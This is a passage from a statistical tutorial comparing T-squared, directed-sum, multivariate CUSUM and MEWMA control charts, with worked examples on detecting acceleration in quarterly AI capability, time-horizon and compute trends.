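T-squared is weak here partly because it has no preferred direction. Perlman recalls the classical result that Hotelling's test is the most powerful of all tests whose result stays the same when the analyst replaces the variables with any full set of linear combinations of them. That requirement is sensible if nothing is known about the likely change, but a monitor who cares mainly about acceleration has a direction in mind and needs to treat "all three series up" differently from "index up, horizon down". T² is also the same for a rise as for a fall of the same size, so three residuals of −2 give 5.45, just as three of +2 do. Fassò, in *One-sided Multivariate Testing and Environmental Monitoring*, describes a similar case in air quality, which gets worse only when pollutants increase.

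The simplest directed statistic adds up the residuals and divides by the standard deviation of the sum:

$$U=\frac{z_1+z_2+\cdots+z_p}{\sqrt{\text{sum of all the entries of }\Sigma}}.$$

In the example, the divisor is √6.6, or 2.57. When the process is in control, U is a z-score, and a one-sided chart with a 0.5% false alarm rate raises an alarm when U exceeds 2.58. Medical statisticians call this O'Brien's test and use it when a treatment should improve several outcomes at once. *Monte Carlo simulation of OLS and linear mixed model inference* gives the test in the same form for t-statistics. According to *A prediction-based test for multiple endpoints*, O'Brien's tests outperform Hotelling's when the effects have the same direction and similar size.

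Three residuals of exactly +2 give U = 2.34, so this chart would not raise an alarm either. But only about one in-control quarter in a hundred would give a sum that high, compared with one in seven for a T² of 5.45. If the true shift is +2 in every series, the sum exceeds its limit 41% of the time, more than twice as often as T², and the average wait for an alarm falls from 5.4 quarters to 2.5. Adding series now helps, raising the chance of detection from 28% with one series to 45% with six.

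Charting the sum recovers only part of the lost sensitivity. If the series were uncorrelated, the sum would detect the same shift 81% of the time. Correlation lowers this to 41%, because three correlated series contain less information about a common change than three independent ones. The T-squared chart detects the shift only 18% of the time because it also tests for shifts in every other direction.

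Equal weights are best in the example only because all the correlations are equal and the expected shift is the same in each series. More generally, the best linear weights are Σ<sup>−1</sup>δ, where δ is the vector of expected shifts, with one entry per series. Bersimis and colleagues give these weights, up to a scale factor, in their account of Healy's cumulative chart. When the expected shift is equal in every standardised series, the weights are the row sums of the inverse correlation matrix. O'Brien used these row sums in a second version of the test.

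*Efficiency of multivariate tests in trials in progressive supranuclear palsy* explains that these weights are lower for highly correlated outcomes and can even be negative. For example, if the index has a correlation of 0.7 with both the horizon and compute, and those two have a correlation of only 0.2 with each other, the weights are −0.91 for the index and +1.36 for each of the others. An index above trend would then count as evidence against acceleration. These weights are correct if the monitor knows Σ and the expected shift exactly, but with a dozen observations it is safer to keep the weights equal and accept a small loss.

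### Joint or separate charts

Besides the sum, the monitor could chart a single series, or chart all three separately and divide the false alarm rate between them. For a true shift of +2 in every series, a two-sided chart of any one series at a 0.5% false alarm rate has a 21% chance of detecting the shift in one quarter, and a one-sided chart has a 28% chance. Both chances are higher than that of the three-series T-squared chart, even though the single-series charts use a third of the data.

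With three separate charts, each gets a third of the 0.5%, which keeps the combined false-alarm rate at or below 0.5% whatever the correlations. The two-sided limits widen to 3.14 standard deviations, and each chart then has a 13% chance of detecting the shift. The chance that at least one chart detects it lies between 13%, if the charts always agreed, and 33%, if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.6, it is 25%. For one-sided charts, the range is 17% to 44%, and the chance at the same correlation is 33%. In both cases, separate charts are more likely than T-squared to detect a joint rise, but less likely than the directed sum.

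The methods rank differently for other shifts. The table gives each method's chance of an alarm in one quarter when its false alarm rate is at most 0.5%.

| True shift (index, horizon, compute) | Squared distance | T-squared | Three two-sided charts | One-sided sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+2, +2, +2) | 5.45 | 18% | 25% | 41% |
| (+2, +2, 0) | 9.09 | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| (+2, 0, 0) | 7.27 | 29% | 13% | 4% |
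| (+2, −2, 0) | 20.0 | 87% | 25% | 0.5% |
| (+2, +2, −2) | 27.3 | 97% | 32% | 4% |

T-squared performs best in every row except the first. Its advantage is modest when one series departs from the others and very large when two series move in opposite directions. The sum performs very badly outside its chosen direction. For a shift of (+2, −2, 0), it raises an alarm no more often than when the process is in control. Someone who expected AI software to improve while compute stayed on trend, the (+2, +2, 0) case, would do better with T-squared than with an equally weighted sum.

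No general theorem favours either joint or separate charts. *Cycle-based signal monitoring using a directionally variant multivariate control chart system* (Zhou, Jin and Jin, 2005) cites Hayter and Tsui's finding that neither is uniformly more powerful if the direction of the shift is unknown. Perlman asks whether tests on one or two variables might often be more powerful than the full T-squared test. The question came from a client who had about 20 physiological measurements on each of about 100 people and wanted a result that was easier to interpret. In the special cases that Perlman could solve, tests on small subsets were more powerful over a wide range of shifts. Those cases have very small samples, and Perlman calls the evidence "fragmentary and incomplete". The best subset may also depend on the true shift, which isn't known in advance.

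Public health simulations also bear on the choice, because health agencies watch many series for outbreaks that would push counts up. Fricker simulated six series and set every method to an in-control ARL of 100. A modified T-squared chart, which raises an alarm only for points in the region where increases are likely, detected increases faster than the ordinary chart for every combination of shift and correlation tested. But at a correlation of 0.3, six one-sided separate charts were faster still, however many series had shifted. When three of the six had shifted, the modified chart was better at correlations near 0 and near 0.9, and the separate charts were better in between. In the three-series example, T-squared is clearly ahead at a correlation of 0.6 when two series shift, so a correlation cut-off from one set of series doesn't carry over to another.

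Yahav and Shmueli (2012), in *Directionally-Sensitive Multivariate Control Charts in Practice*, got a result more favourable to joint charts. They used daily emergency department counts from a US city, divided into 13 groups of symptoms, and added artificial spikes of one to four standard deviations to random subsets of the series. All four of their direction-sensitive joint charts, two of them based on T-squared, gave a better trade-off between true and false alarms than 13 separate charts. The design probably favoured the joint charts, because a spike in only some of the series breaks the usual correlation, and T-squared is good at detecting that. Yahav and Shmueli call for a more thorough comparison.

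One of their corrections is simple enough to apply by hand. The chart uses the T-squared limit for twice the intended false alarm rate, but raises an alarm only if the residuals also add up to more than zero. Half of all in-control alarms have a negative sum, so this restores the intended rate. In the three-series example, the limit falls from 12.84 to 11.34, and the chance of detecting the joint rise goes up from 18% to 25%. The correction makes detection less likely when series move in opposite directions. For a shift of (+2, −2, 0), the sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so the chance of detection falls from 87% to below 50%. Yahav and Shmueli found the same weakness when they combined a positive spike in one series with a negative spike in another. Their second correction, which fits the best set of non-negative shifts to each observation, raised unwanted alarms for pure decreases.

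A monitor who wants to catch both a joint rise and a split can run two charts. Zhou and colleagues did this for a forging press, where engineers knew how certain faults changed the force signal but could not list every possible fault. They combined a chi-squared chart for unknown faults with a directed chart for each known one, and raised an alarm if any chart did. They proved that, with one known fault and a fixed overall false alarm rate, allocating more of that rate to the directed chart always improves detection of the known fault. Doing so can worsen detection of unknown faults.

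For the AI example, the monitor could split the 0.5% false-alarm rate equally between T-squared and the one-sided sum, which makes the limits 14.3 for T² and 2.81 for U. The pair detects the joint rise 32% of the time, against 18% for T-squared alone, and detects the (+2, −2, 0) shift 82% of the time, against 87%. This trade-off is worthwhile if the main concern is acceleration. The monitor must fix the direction and the split before monitoring begins, because choosing the direction that best fits the newest residuals would cause the extra false alarms that the limits are meant to prevent. The pair still misses a joint rise of two standard deviations in about two quarters out of three, because both charts use only the newest quarter and ignore any smaller rises before it.

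## Multivariate CUSUM charts

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up residuals from one quarter to the next, so a run of small departures can raise an alarm even if no single quarter would. E. S. Page introduced the chart for one series in 1954. Statisticians have since proposed several multivariate versions (MCUSUM), which differ mainly in whether the user has to specify the direction of the change in advance.

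### One series

For a standardised residual z<sub>t</sub>, the chart starts from S<sub>0</sub> = 0 and calculates

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k).$$

The chart raises an alarm when the sum S<sub>t</sub> exceeds the limit h. Every quarter, it subtracts the allowance k from the sum. When the process is in control, the residuals average zero, so the sum drifts down but can't fall below zero. If the average residual rises above k and stays there, the sum drifts up.

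For example, with k = 0.5 and h = 3.5, quarterly residuals of 0.3, −0.8, 1.2, 0.9, 1.6, 0.4, 1.5 and 1.3 give sums of 0, 0, 0.7, 1.1, 2.2, 2.1, 3.1 and 3.9. The sum first exceeds 3.5 in the eighth quarter, which triggers the alarm, although no residual was above 1.6. The sum last rose above zero in the third quarter, which gives a rough date for the start of the change.

The usual choice of k is half the shift that the monitor wants to detect. Fricker explains this by treating the CUSUM as a running comparison of two hypotheses. If the mean has moved from 0 to δ, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one normal residual is

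$$\log\frac{f_\delta(z)}{f_0(z)}=\delta\left(z-\frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

Dividing by δ leaves z − δ/2, the amount the CUSUM adds each quarter when k = δ/2. The sum therefore measures the evidence for a shift of δ and resets to zero whenever the evidence favours no change.

The limit h sets the trade-off between false alarms and speed of detection. *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) uses David Siegmund's approximation to calculate average run lengths (ARLs). With k = 0.5, the approximation gives an in-control ARL of 200 at h = 3.5, and a lasting shift of one standard deviation takes 7.3 quarters to detect on average. Raising h to 4.4 increases the in-control ARL to 500 and the detection time to 9.1 quarters. A one-sided chart of single residuals with an in-control ARL of 200 would take about 17 quarters to detect the same shift.

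This chart detects only rises. To detect falls as well, the monitor has to run a second CUSUM on −z<sub>t</sub>.

### Why there is no single version for vectors

The formula does not work when z<sub>t</sub> is a vector because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the maximum of two vectors is undefined. For example, the vector (2, −1, 0) is neither above zero nor below it.

Going back to the likelihood ratio doesn't settle the matter, because infinitely many shifts in three series have the same statistical distance, whereas a shift of a given size in one series can only go up or down. *Multivariate statistical process control charts based on the approximate sequential χ² test* notes that the likelihood ratio for a shift of known distance but unknown direction has no closed form.

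Woodall and Ncube (1985) avoided the problem by running a separate CUSUM for each series and raising an alarm when any of them did. Like other sets of separate charts, this ignores the correlations between the series. Other methods either reduce each vector to a single number and add up those numbers, or add up the vectors and find another way to pull the total towards zero.

### Healy's chart for a stated direction

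Healy (1987) assumed that the monitor can name the shift in advance, as a vector δ with one entry per series. The likelihood ratio is then easy to write down. If d is the statistical distance of δ, the chart is

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+a'z_t-\frac{d}{2}\right),\qquad a=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{d},\qquad d=\sqrt{\delta'\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The product a′z<sub>t</sub> is a weighted sum of the quarter's residuals and has variance 1 when the process is in control. This is therefore an ordinary CUSUM of one standardised series with k = d/2, and, as Bersimis and colleagues note, all the theory for one series applies. So for a given k, the limit h is the same however many series there are.

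In the three-series example, if the monitor expects the index, the horizon and compute all to rise by one standard deviation, every weight is 0.39 and the chart accumulates the directed sum from the T-squared section. If the monitor instead expects the two capability series to rise while compute stays on trend, δ is (1, 1, 0) and the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and −0.90. Compute has the largest weight in absolute terms, and it is negative because, at a correlation of 0.6, a high compute residual would partly explain high capability residuals. As a result, a lasting fall in compute of one standard deviation would also raise an alarm, after about nine quarters on average, even with both capability series on trend.

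### Adding up distances

Crosier (1988) proposed two charts that need no stated direction. The first puts the statistical distance T<sub>t</sub> of each quarter's residuals through an ordinary CUSUM:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+T_t-k).$$

A distance is never negative, so its average is above zero even in control. For three series, noise alone produces an average distance of 1.60, and k has to be larger than that. Crosier found that the best k was close to the square root of the number of series, which is 1.73 here. Pignatiello and Runger (1990) tried the same approach with T-squared in place of T and an allowance of p + d²/2.

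Bersimis and colleagues report that neither chart has good average run lengths. This is because a distance has no direction, so noise can't cancel. If the residuals are (1, 1, 1) in one quarter and (−1, −1, −1) in the next, the vectors sum to zero, but the distances, which are 1.17 each, sum to 2.34.

Noise also hides much of a real shift. A lasting shift of (1, 1, 0) has a statistical distance of 1.51, but it raises the average of T<sub>t</sub> only from 1.60 to 2.14, a rise of 0.8 standard deviations of T<sub>t</sub>. In a chart that adds up vectors, the same shift moves the average by the full 1.51 standard deviations along the direction of the shift.

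The squared version also can't distinguish a shift from an increase in scatter. Healy also derived a CUSUM for the case in which the whole covariance matrix grows by a factor C. It too adds up T-squared, with an allowance of pC ln C/(C − 1), which is 4.16 for three series and a doubling of the variances. Pignatiello and Runger's allowance for a shift of (1, 1, 0) is 4.14, so the two charts are practically the same. An alarm might therefore mean that AI progress has left its trend, or only that the evaluations have become noisier.

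### Adding up vectors

Crosier's second chart keeps the direction by accumulating the vector itself. It starts from S<sub>0</sub> = 0, now a vector of zeros. Each quarter the monitor adds the new residuals to the accumulated vector and finds the statistical length of the result:

$$C_t=\sqrt{(S_{t-1}+z_t)'\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(S_{t-1}+z_t)}.$$

The next step shrinks the vector towards zero by a length k, without changing its direction:

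$$S_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } C_t\le k,\\[4pt](S_{t-1}+z_t)\left(1-\dfrac{k}{C_t}\right) & \text{if } C_t>k.\end{cases}$$

The chart raises an alarm when the length of S<sub>t</sub> exceeds h. That length is C<sub>t</sub> − k after any quarter without a reset. Shrinking serves the same purpose as subtracting k and taking the maximum for one series. Fricker remarks that Crosier arrived at the rule ad hoc and kept it because it did well in simulations.

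Pignatiello and Runger's other chart, MC1, leaves the accumulated vector alone and subtracts the allowance from its length. Let n<sub>t</sub> be the number of quarters since the chart last stood at zero, counting the current one, and let D<sub>t</sub> be the plain sum of the residual vectors over those quarters. Then

$$MC1_t=\max\left(0,\;\sqrt{D_t'\,\Sigma^{-1}D_t}-k\,n_t\right).$$

Whenever MC1<sub>t</sub> is zero, the sum starts afresh in the next quarter.

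The two charts agree exactly while every residual vector points the same way. When the directions vary, Crosier's deductions also point in different directions and partly offset one another, whereas MC1 subtracts the full k from the length each time. Crosier's total therefore tends to be larger and needs a higher limit.

Bersimis and colleagues say MC1 detects shifts faster, while Fricker and Chen and colleagues say the two charts perform similarly. As with T-squared, when μ and Σ are known, each chart's detection speed depends on the shift only through its statistical distance, so both charts give a joint rise the same reduced weight.

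### The example with a lasting shift

Suppose the index and the horizon move one standard deviation above trend and stay there, compute remains on trend, and there is no noise. Every quarter's residual vector is then (1, 1, 0), with a T-squared of 2.27 and a distance of 1.51. The T-squared chart would never raise an alarm because its limit is 12.84.

With k = 0.5, Crosier's vector chart shrinks the first quarter's vector by a third, to (0.67, 0.67, 0), which has a length of 1.01. In the second quarter the vector grows to (1.67, 1.67, 0) and then shrinks to (1.34, 1.34, 0), which has a length of 2.02. MC1 gives the same values, because each quarter adds 1.51 to the length of the sum and 0.5 to the amount subtracted from it, a net increase of 1.01.

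*The Performance of MCUSUM Control Charts* (Nidsunkid, Borkowski and Budsaba, 2018) gives a limit of 6.88 for Crosier's chart with three series, k = 0.5 and an in-control ARL of 200. The total is 6.05 after six quarters and 7.05 after seven, so the alarm comes in the seventh quarter.

*Multivariate JS Control Chart* (Yu, 2010) gives a limit of 7.51 for MC1, which the chart passes in the eighth quarter. But that limit allows for a mean estimated from 100 baseline observations, so it isn't directly comparable with Crosier's. When Yu made the estimated mean more accurate by pulling it towards a target value, the limit fell to 6.39. The limit would be even lower if the mean were known exactly, so on equal terms with Crosier's chart, MC1 would raise its alarm by the seventh quarter at the latest.

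Crosier's distance chart would never signal in this noiseless example, because the distance of 1.51 is less than the chart's allowance of 1.73. With noise, the average distance is 2.14, which exceeds the allowance, so the chart would eventually signal. The noiseless calculation is more realistic for the vector charts. In simulations by Nidsunkid and colleagues, Crosier's vector chart took an average of 6.6 observations (standard deviation 2.2) to detect a shift with a distance of 1.52. T-squared would take about 20 quarters at the same in-control ARL.

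An acceleration in AI progress would more likely appear as a steeper trend, with residuals that keep growing, than as a sudden step. Suppose the index and the horizon each rise a further 0.25 standard deviations above the old trend every quarter. Without noise, Crosier's chart signals in the seventh quarter and T-squared in the tenth. Accumulating residuals helps less here than it does for a sudden step, because the newest residual is always the largest.

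### Choosing k and h

For Crosier's vector chart, k should again be about half the statistical distance of the shift that matters most. Simulations by Nidsunkid and colleagues show how much performance suffers when k is not matched to the shift. The table gives average run lengths for three series, with h set for an in-control ARL of 200 under normally distributed residuals.

| k | h | In control | Distance 0.45 | Distance 1.03 | Distance 1.52 | Distance 3.10 | In control, heavy tails |
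|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.88 | 199 | 37.8 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 154 |
| 1.0 | 3.77 | 199 | 61.5 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 77 |
| 1.5 | 2.42 | 200 | 92.6 | 17.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 48 |

A larger k allows a lower h, so the chart reacts faster to big shifts and much more slowly to small ones. For a shift of about 1.5, the reaction times of all three settings are within 1.2 quarters of each other.

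Setting k to half the distance is only a rough guide. Khoo, Teh and colleagues (2011), in *A Comparison on the MRL Performances of Optimal MEWMA and Optimal MCUSUM*, took k from published tables of optimal values for two series. The tables gave 0.35 for a distance of 0.5 and 0.675 for a distance of 1, both more than half the distance. Using the k meant for the other distance slows detection only moderately. The median time to detect a shift of 0.5 rises from 30 observations to 39, and for a shift of 1 it rises from 10 to 12.

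The last column of the table gives a better reason to keep k small. It shows the in-control ARL when the residuals follow a multivariate t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than the normal. The ARL falls by about a quarter at k = 0.5 and by three quarters at k = 1.5, where the limit is so low that one or two extreme observations can reach it. AI residuals could well have heavy tails, since a single release can raise the best score by as much as it usually rises over several quarters.

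The limit h also rises with the number of series. For k = 0.5 and an ARL of 200, Chen and colleagues recalculated Crosier's limits as 5.49 for two series, 9.38 for five, 14.92 for ten and 24.70 for twenty. A shift with a distance of 1 takes 9.8 observations to detect with two series and 27 with twenty. Adding a benchmark to the chart only helps if it increases the distance of the shift enough to offset the higher limit.

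All these limits are set to give a chosen ARL, which is a poor target for someone monitoring for only 12 quarters. The vector starts at zero and takes time to grow, so false alarms are rarer in the first few quarters than later. The chance of a false alarm within 12 quarters is therefore below the 5.8% of a memoryless chart with the same ARL. Someone who accepts a 10% chance could use an h below 6.88 and detect changes sooner, but would have to find that h by simulation.

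### Can a monitor of AI name the direction?

Healy's approach detects a shift faster when the shift is in the stated direction. Chen and colleagues simulated a chart of this kind with k = 0.5 and an in-control ARL of 200. With three series and a shift of 1.5 in the stated direction, it took 4.3 observations on average, while Crosier's chart took 6.6 for a shift of almost the same size. The gap widens as series are added. A correctly aimed chart needs about 7.3 observations to detect a shift of 1, whether there are two series or twenty.

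Chen and colleagues present these results as evidence for their own chart, which picks a direction from the principal components of the covariance matrix (the uncorrelated combinations of the series that account for their variance). But the shifts they simulated for it lay exactly along the chosen direction, so the results only show how well the chart performs when that direction is correct. The covariance matrix doesn't make AI progress more likely to change in that direction. In the running example, the direction isn't unique, because two of the three components have equal variance and any rotation of those two would be equally valid.

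They also say it is extremely rare in practice to know the direction of a future shift. Someone monitoring AI can narrow it down a little more than a factory engineer can, because most of the concern is about acceleration. But the direction of an acceleration depends on its cause. It is (1, 1, 1) if hardware drives the acceleration, and closer to (1, 1, 0) if better algorithms do.

At a correlation of 0.6, only 52% of the statistical distance of a (1, 1, 0) shift lies along the (1, 1, 1) direction, even though the two vectors look similar. The next table compares average detection times in quarters, with k = 0.5 and an in-control ARL of 200 for every chart. The figures for Healy's charts use Siegmund's approximation, and those for Crosier's vector chart are interpolated between values simulated by Nidsunkid and colleagues.

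| True lasting shift (index, horizon, compute) | Healy, aimed at (1, 1, 1) | Healy, aimed at (1, 1, 0) | Crosier's vector chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 32 | 11 | 8 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 200 | 200 | 4 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | about 1 million | about 12,000 | 9 |

A correct guess leads to detection about three quarters sooner, and choosing the wrong one of the two accelerations delays it by four to seven quarters. Like the one-quarter sum, both of Healy's charts miss equal and opposite moves in the index and the horizon.

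Fricker writes that Healy's chart is slower than Crosier's even for shifts close to the stated one. That seems too strong for this example, where Healy's chart is faster as long as about 70% of the shift's distance lies along the stated direction. The warning is still useful if "close" means close in the raw numbers, as the two accelerations show.

The bottom row shows a slowdown. Healy's chart subtracts when progress falls below trend, so during a general slowdown its sum stays at zero and an alarm is even less likely than when nothing has changed. Adding a second chart aimed at (−1, −1, −1) fixes this. To keep the overall ARL at 200, each chart needs an ARL of 400, which raises h from 3.5 to about 4.2. Detecting a joint rise then takes 6.9 quarters instead of 5.9, which is still faster than Crosier's chart. The extra quarter is worth accepting for anyone who would want to know about a slowdown.

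The same approach can cover both kinds of acceleration with four charts, aimed at (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and their opposites. If each chart has an ARL of 800, the overall ARL is roughly 200 or more. The average wait is then at most about 8 quarters for a joint rise and 5.5 for a rise in capabilities alone, compared with 9 and 7 for Crosier's chart. Most of the advantage over Crosier's chart is therefore lost, and the four charts still miss a divergence between the index and the horizon.

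A less demanding option is for the analyst to specify only that the chart should detect increases. Fricker changed Crosier's vector chart so that, after each shrinking step, any negative entry of the accumulated vector becomes zero. Series below trend then can't build up a negative total, and the analyst doesn't have to specify which series will rise or by how much. In simulations of disease surveillance, this was the preferred method among those compared. On real health data, it did about as well as a set of separate CUSUMs. Detecting slowdowns again requires a second, mirrored chart.

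With three series, the direction-free chart is a sensible default. It takes two or three quarters longer to detect a shift than a chart designed for exactly the right direction, but it avoids the very long delays that follow a bad guess. The case for specifying a direction gets stronger as the number of series grows. With ten series at a correlation of 0.6, Crosier's chart takes about 14 quarters to detect a joint rise of one standard deviation, while a CUSUM of the equally weighted sum takes between five and six.

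## The multivariate EWMA chart and a comparison of the three charts

The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA) chart also combines evidence from several quarters, but it averages the residuals instead of adding them. Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992) introduced it in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* as an extension of the EWMA chart for one series.

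### An average with fading weights

With z<sub>t</sub> again the vector of standardised residuals in quarter t, the chart starts from w<sub>0</sub> = 0 and calculates

$$w_t=r\,z_t+(1-r)\,w_{t-1}.$$

The smoothing constant r lies between 0 and 1. The newest quarter gets weight r, the one before it r(1 − r), the one before that r(1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. With r = 0.1 these weights are 10%, 9% and 8.1%. The weights shrink slowly, so after 12 quarters the starting value of zero still has 28% of the weight.

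An average is less noisy than a single residual, so the chart has to measure w<sub>t</sub> against its own covariance matrix, which is

$$\Sigma_{w,t}=\frac{r}{2-r}\left[1-(1-r)^{2t}\right]\Sigma .$$

The factor in square brackets approaches 1 as t grows, which leaves the long-run covariance, r/(2 − r) Σ. For r = 0.1 that is Σ/19, so the standard deviations are less than a quarter of those of a single quarter's residuals. The chart raises an alarm when

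$$Q_t=w_t'\,\Sigma_{w,t}^{-1}\,w_t$$

exceeds its limit. If r = 1, the average is just the newest residual vector, its covariance is Σ, and Q<sub>t</sub> is T-squared.

Lowry and colleagues found the limits by simulation. *Multivariate Control Charts* reproduces their values for r = 0.1 and an in-control ARL of about 200. The next table shows these values next to the T-squared limits for the same ARL.

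| Number of series | MEWMA limit, r = 0.1 | T-squared limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.66 | 10.60 |
| 3 | 10.79 | 12.84 |
| 4 | 12.73 | 14.86 |
| 5 | 14.56 | 16.75 |
| 10 | 22.67 | 25.19 |
| 20 | 37.01 | 40.00 |

The MEWMA limits are lower because consecutive averages share most of their data. At the same limit, a chance crossing is less likely among 200 overlapping averages than among 200 independent residual vectors.

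All these figures assume that the monitor knows Σ and the trend, which nobody does after 12 quarters.

### Which covariance the published limit assumes

The exact and long-run covariances differ most at the start. The exact variance is 19% of the long-run variance after one quarter and 92% after 12 quarters. The difference soon stops mattering in a factory with thousands of observations, but it lasts for most of a three-year period of quarterly monitoring.

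The published limit of 10.79 is for the long-run form. Knoth (2018), in *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, solved the equations for the ARL numerically with the long-run covariance and got a limit of 10.78 for three series. A simulation with a billion repetitions confirmed that this limit gives an ARL of 200. The agreement matters because Knoth had earlier found that a popular program for these calculations, used in MINITAB and STATISTICA, is inaccurate when there are few series.

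With the long-run covariance, the chart is very insensitive at first and becomes more sensitive only slowly. In the first quarter, Q<sub>1</sub> is only 0.19 times T-squared, so T-squared would have to reach 57 to raise an alarm. Knoth calculates that a chart that has run for a long time without an alarm has an in-control ARL of 192, compared with 200 for a new one, so starting at zero adds about eight quarters to the average time before a false alarm. That implies roughly a 2% chance of a false alarm in the first 12 quarters, when a monitor might have been willing to accept 10%.

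The exact covariance removes this caution. Bersimis and colleagues call the result a natural fast initial response. But if the limit stays at 10.79, the chance of a false alarm in the first quarter is 1.3%, and the ARL falls below 200.

The exact form also lets the monitor choose a limit for a short monitoring period without simulation. When the process is in control and the residuals are independent and normal, Q<sub>t</sub> has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom in every quarter. For three series, Q<sub>t</sub> exceeds 11.74 with probability 0.83% in each quarter, so the chance of any false alarm in 12 quarters is at most 10%, and the overlap between the averages makes it lower. This limit also keeps the in-control ARL above 200, so it suits either target.

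### Choosing r

A small r averages away more noise and is better for small, lasting shifts, while a large r lets the chart react sooner to big ones. Knoth concludes that values between 0.1 and 0.2, already popular for single series, also suit the multivariate chart when the shift has a statistical distance of about 1, and that r should increase with the size of the shift. For a distance of 1 and an in-control ARL of 500, the best r is 0.104 with four series and 0.086 with ten. The best r is slightly larger when the in-control ARL is shorter.

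The limit rises towards the T-squared limit as r increases. For three series and an ARL of 1,000, the manual for Knoth's software (Knoth, 2024, *Statistical Process Control*) gives limits of 13.60 at r = 0.05, 14.76 at r = 0.1 and 15.82 at r = 0.25. The T-squared limit for the same ARL is 16.27.

The chart can also use a different r for each series, such as a larger r for a series with less noise. Bersimis and colleagues note that how quickly it detects a shift then depends on the shift's direction. With a single r and a known mean and Σ, detection speed depends only on the shift's statistical distance, as it does for T-squared and the direction-free MCUSUM charts. The MEWMA therefore also gives less weight to a joint rise. It takes about nine quarters to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation in all three series of the example, the same as Crosier's chart. A monitor who only wants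 to detect increases can use Fassò's one-sided MEWMA instead.

### A lasting step in the example

The earlier example was a noiseless, lasting shift of (1, 1, 0) in index, horizon and compute, which T-squared never detects. Under this shift, the average starts at zero and after t quarters has moved a fraction 1 − 0.9<sup>t</sup> of the way to (1, 1, 0).

| Quarter | Average for index and horizon | Q<sub>t</sub>, long-run covariance | Q<sub>t</sub>, exact covariance |
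|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 7.2 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 11.8 | 15.2 |

With the long-run covariance, the chart crosses the limit of 10.79 in quarter seven, the same quarter in which Crosier's MCUSUM signals. With the exact covariance, it crosses 10.79 in quarter five, but part of that gain comes from a higher false-alarm rate, because 10.79 is too low for this form. With the limit of 11.74, it signals in quarter six.

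With the exact covariance and the limit of 11.74, the chart gives an alarm in quarter six for any r up to 0.2. At r = 0.3, the weight on older data falls too quickly, and the alarm takes nine quarters.

### A change of slope

An acceleration is a change of slope, so the residuals from the old trend grow over time. Suppose the index and the horizon each rise a further half a standard deviation above the old trend every quarter. The residual vector in quarter t is then 0.5 × t × (1, 1, 0), and T-squared is 0.57t<sup>2</sup>. It reaches 9.1 in quarter four and 14.2 in quarter five, when the T-squared chart signals. The MEWMA chart also signals in quarter five with the long-run covariance, but in quarter four with the exact covariance.

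The table shows when each chart would signal for other slopes if there were no noise. The MCUSUM is Crosier's vector chart with k = 0.5. The exact MEWMA uses the limit of 11.74, and the other charts use their limits for an ARL of 200.

| Extra rise per quarter (standard deviations) | T-squared | MCUSUM | MEWMA, long-run | MEWMA, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
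| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Memory helps a lot when the acceleration is slow but hardly at all when it is fast. The MEWMA gives the newest and largest residual only a tenth of the weight. When the acceleration is fast, that residual is often large enough to raise an alarm by itself by the time the older ones have added up enough to matter.

Noise narrows the gap further, because each quarter it may push a growing residual over the T-squared limit. At a slope of 0.25, T-squared takes 7.3 quarters on average to signal, while a rough calculation for the long-run MEWMA gives about 6.5. At a slope of 0.5, the averages are 4.3 and about 4.5, so the simpler T-squared chart is, if anything, slightly faster.

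These slopes are fairly close to the real index's acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an extra 1.75 points a quarter. That is 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations a quarter, based on the standard deviations of the nine- and ten-quarter baselines (1.95 and 2.80 points). The charts differ least in this range.

If the index and the horizon had both accelerated this much, T-squared and the long-run MEWMA would signal in quarter three with the smaller standard deviation and in quarter four with the larger one. This assumption is generous because Epoch found a smaller and later acceleration in METR's horizon. If only the index had accelerated, T-squared would signal in quarter three with the smaller standard deviation and in quarter five with the larger one, while the MEWMA would signal in quarter four with either.

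So for an acceleration as abrupt as Epoch AI's estimate, the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of chart. Both baselines also rely heavily on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI says to treat with caution. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the slope measured in standard deviations would be half as steep, and a chart that accumulates past observations would be useful again.

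### Published comparisons

Most published comparisons use step changes. The next table gives the average number of quarters until an alarm for three series, r = 0.1 and an in-control ARL of 200. The MEWMA figures and the T-squared figure for a distance of 1 come from Knoth. The other T-squared figures follow from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes T-squared after a shift.

| Statistical distance of the shift | T-squared | MEWMA, shift at the start | MEWMA, shift after a long quiet period |
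|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 31.9 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 52.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| 1.5 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The lasting shift of (1, 1, 0) has a distance of 1.51, so the MEWMA detects it about three times as fast as T-squared. For very large shifts T-squared is faster, because it doesn't average the newest quarter with earlier ones. Knoth puts the crossover somewhere above a distance of 2, and higher with more series.

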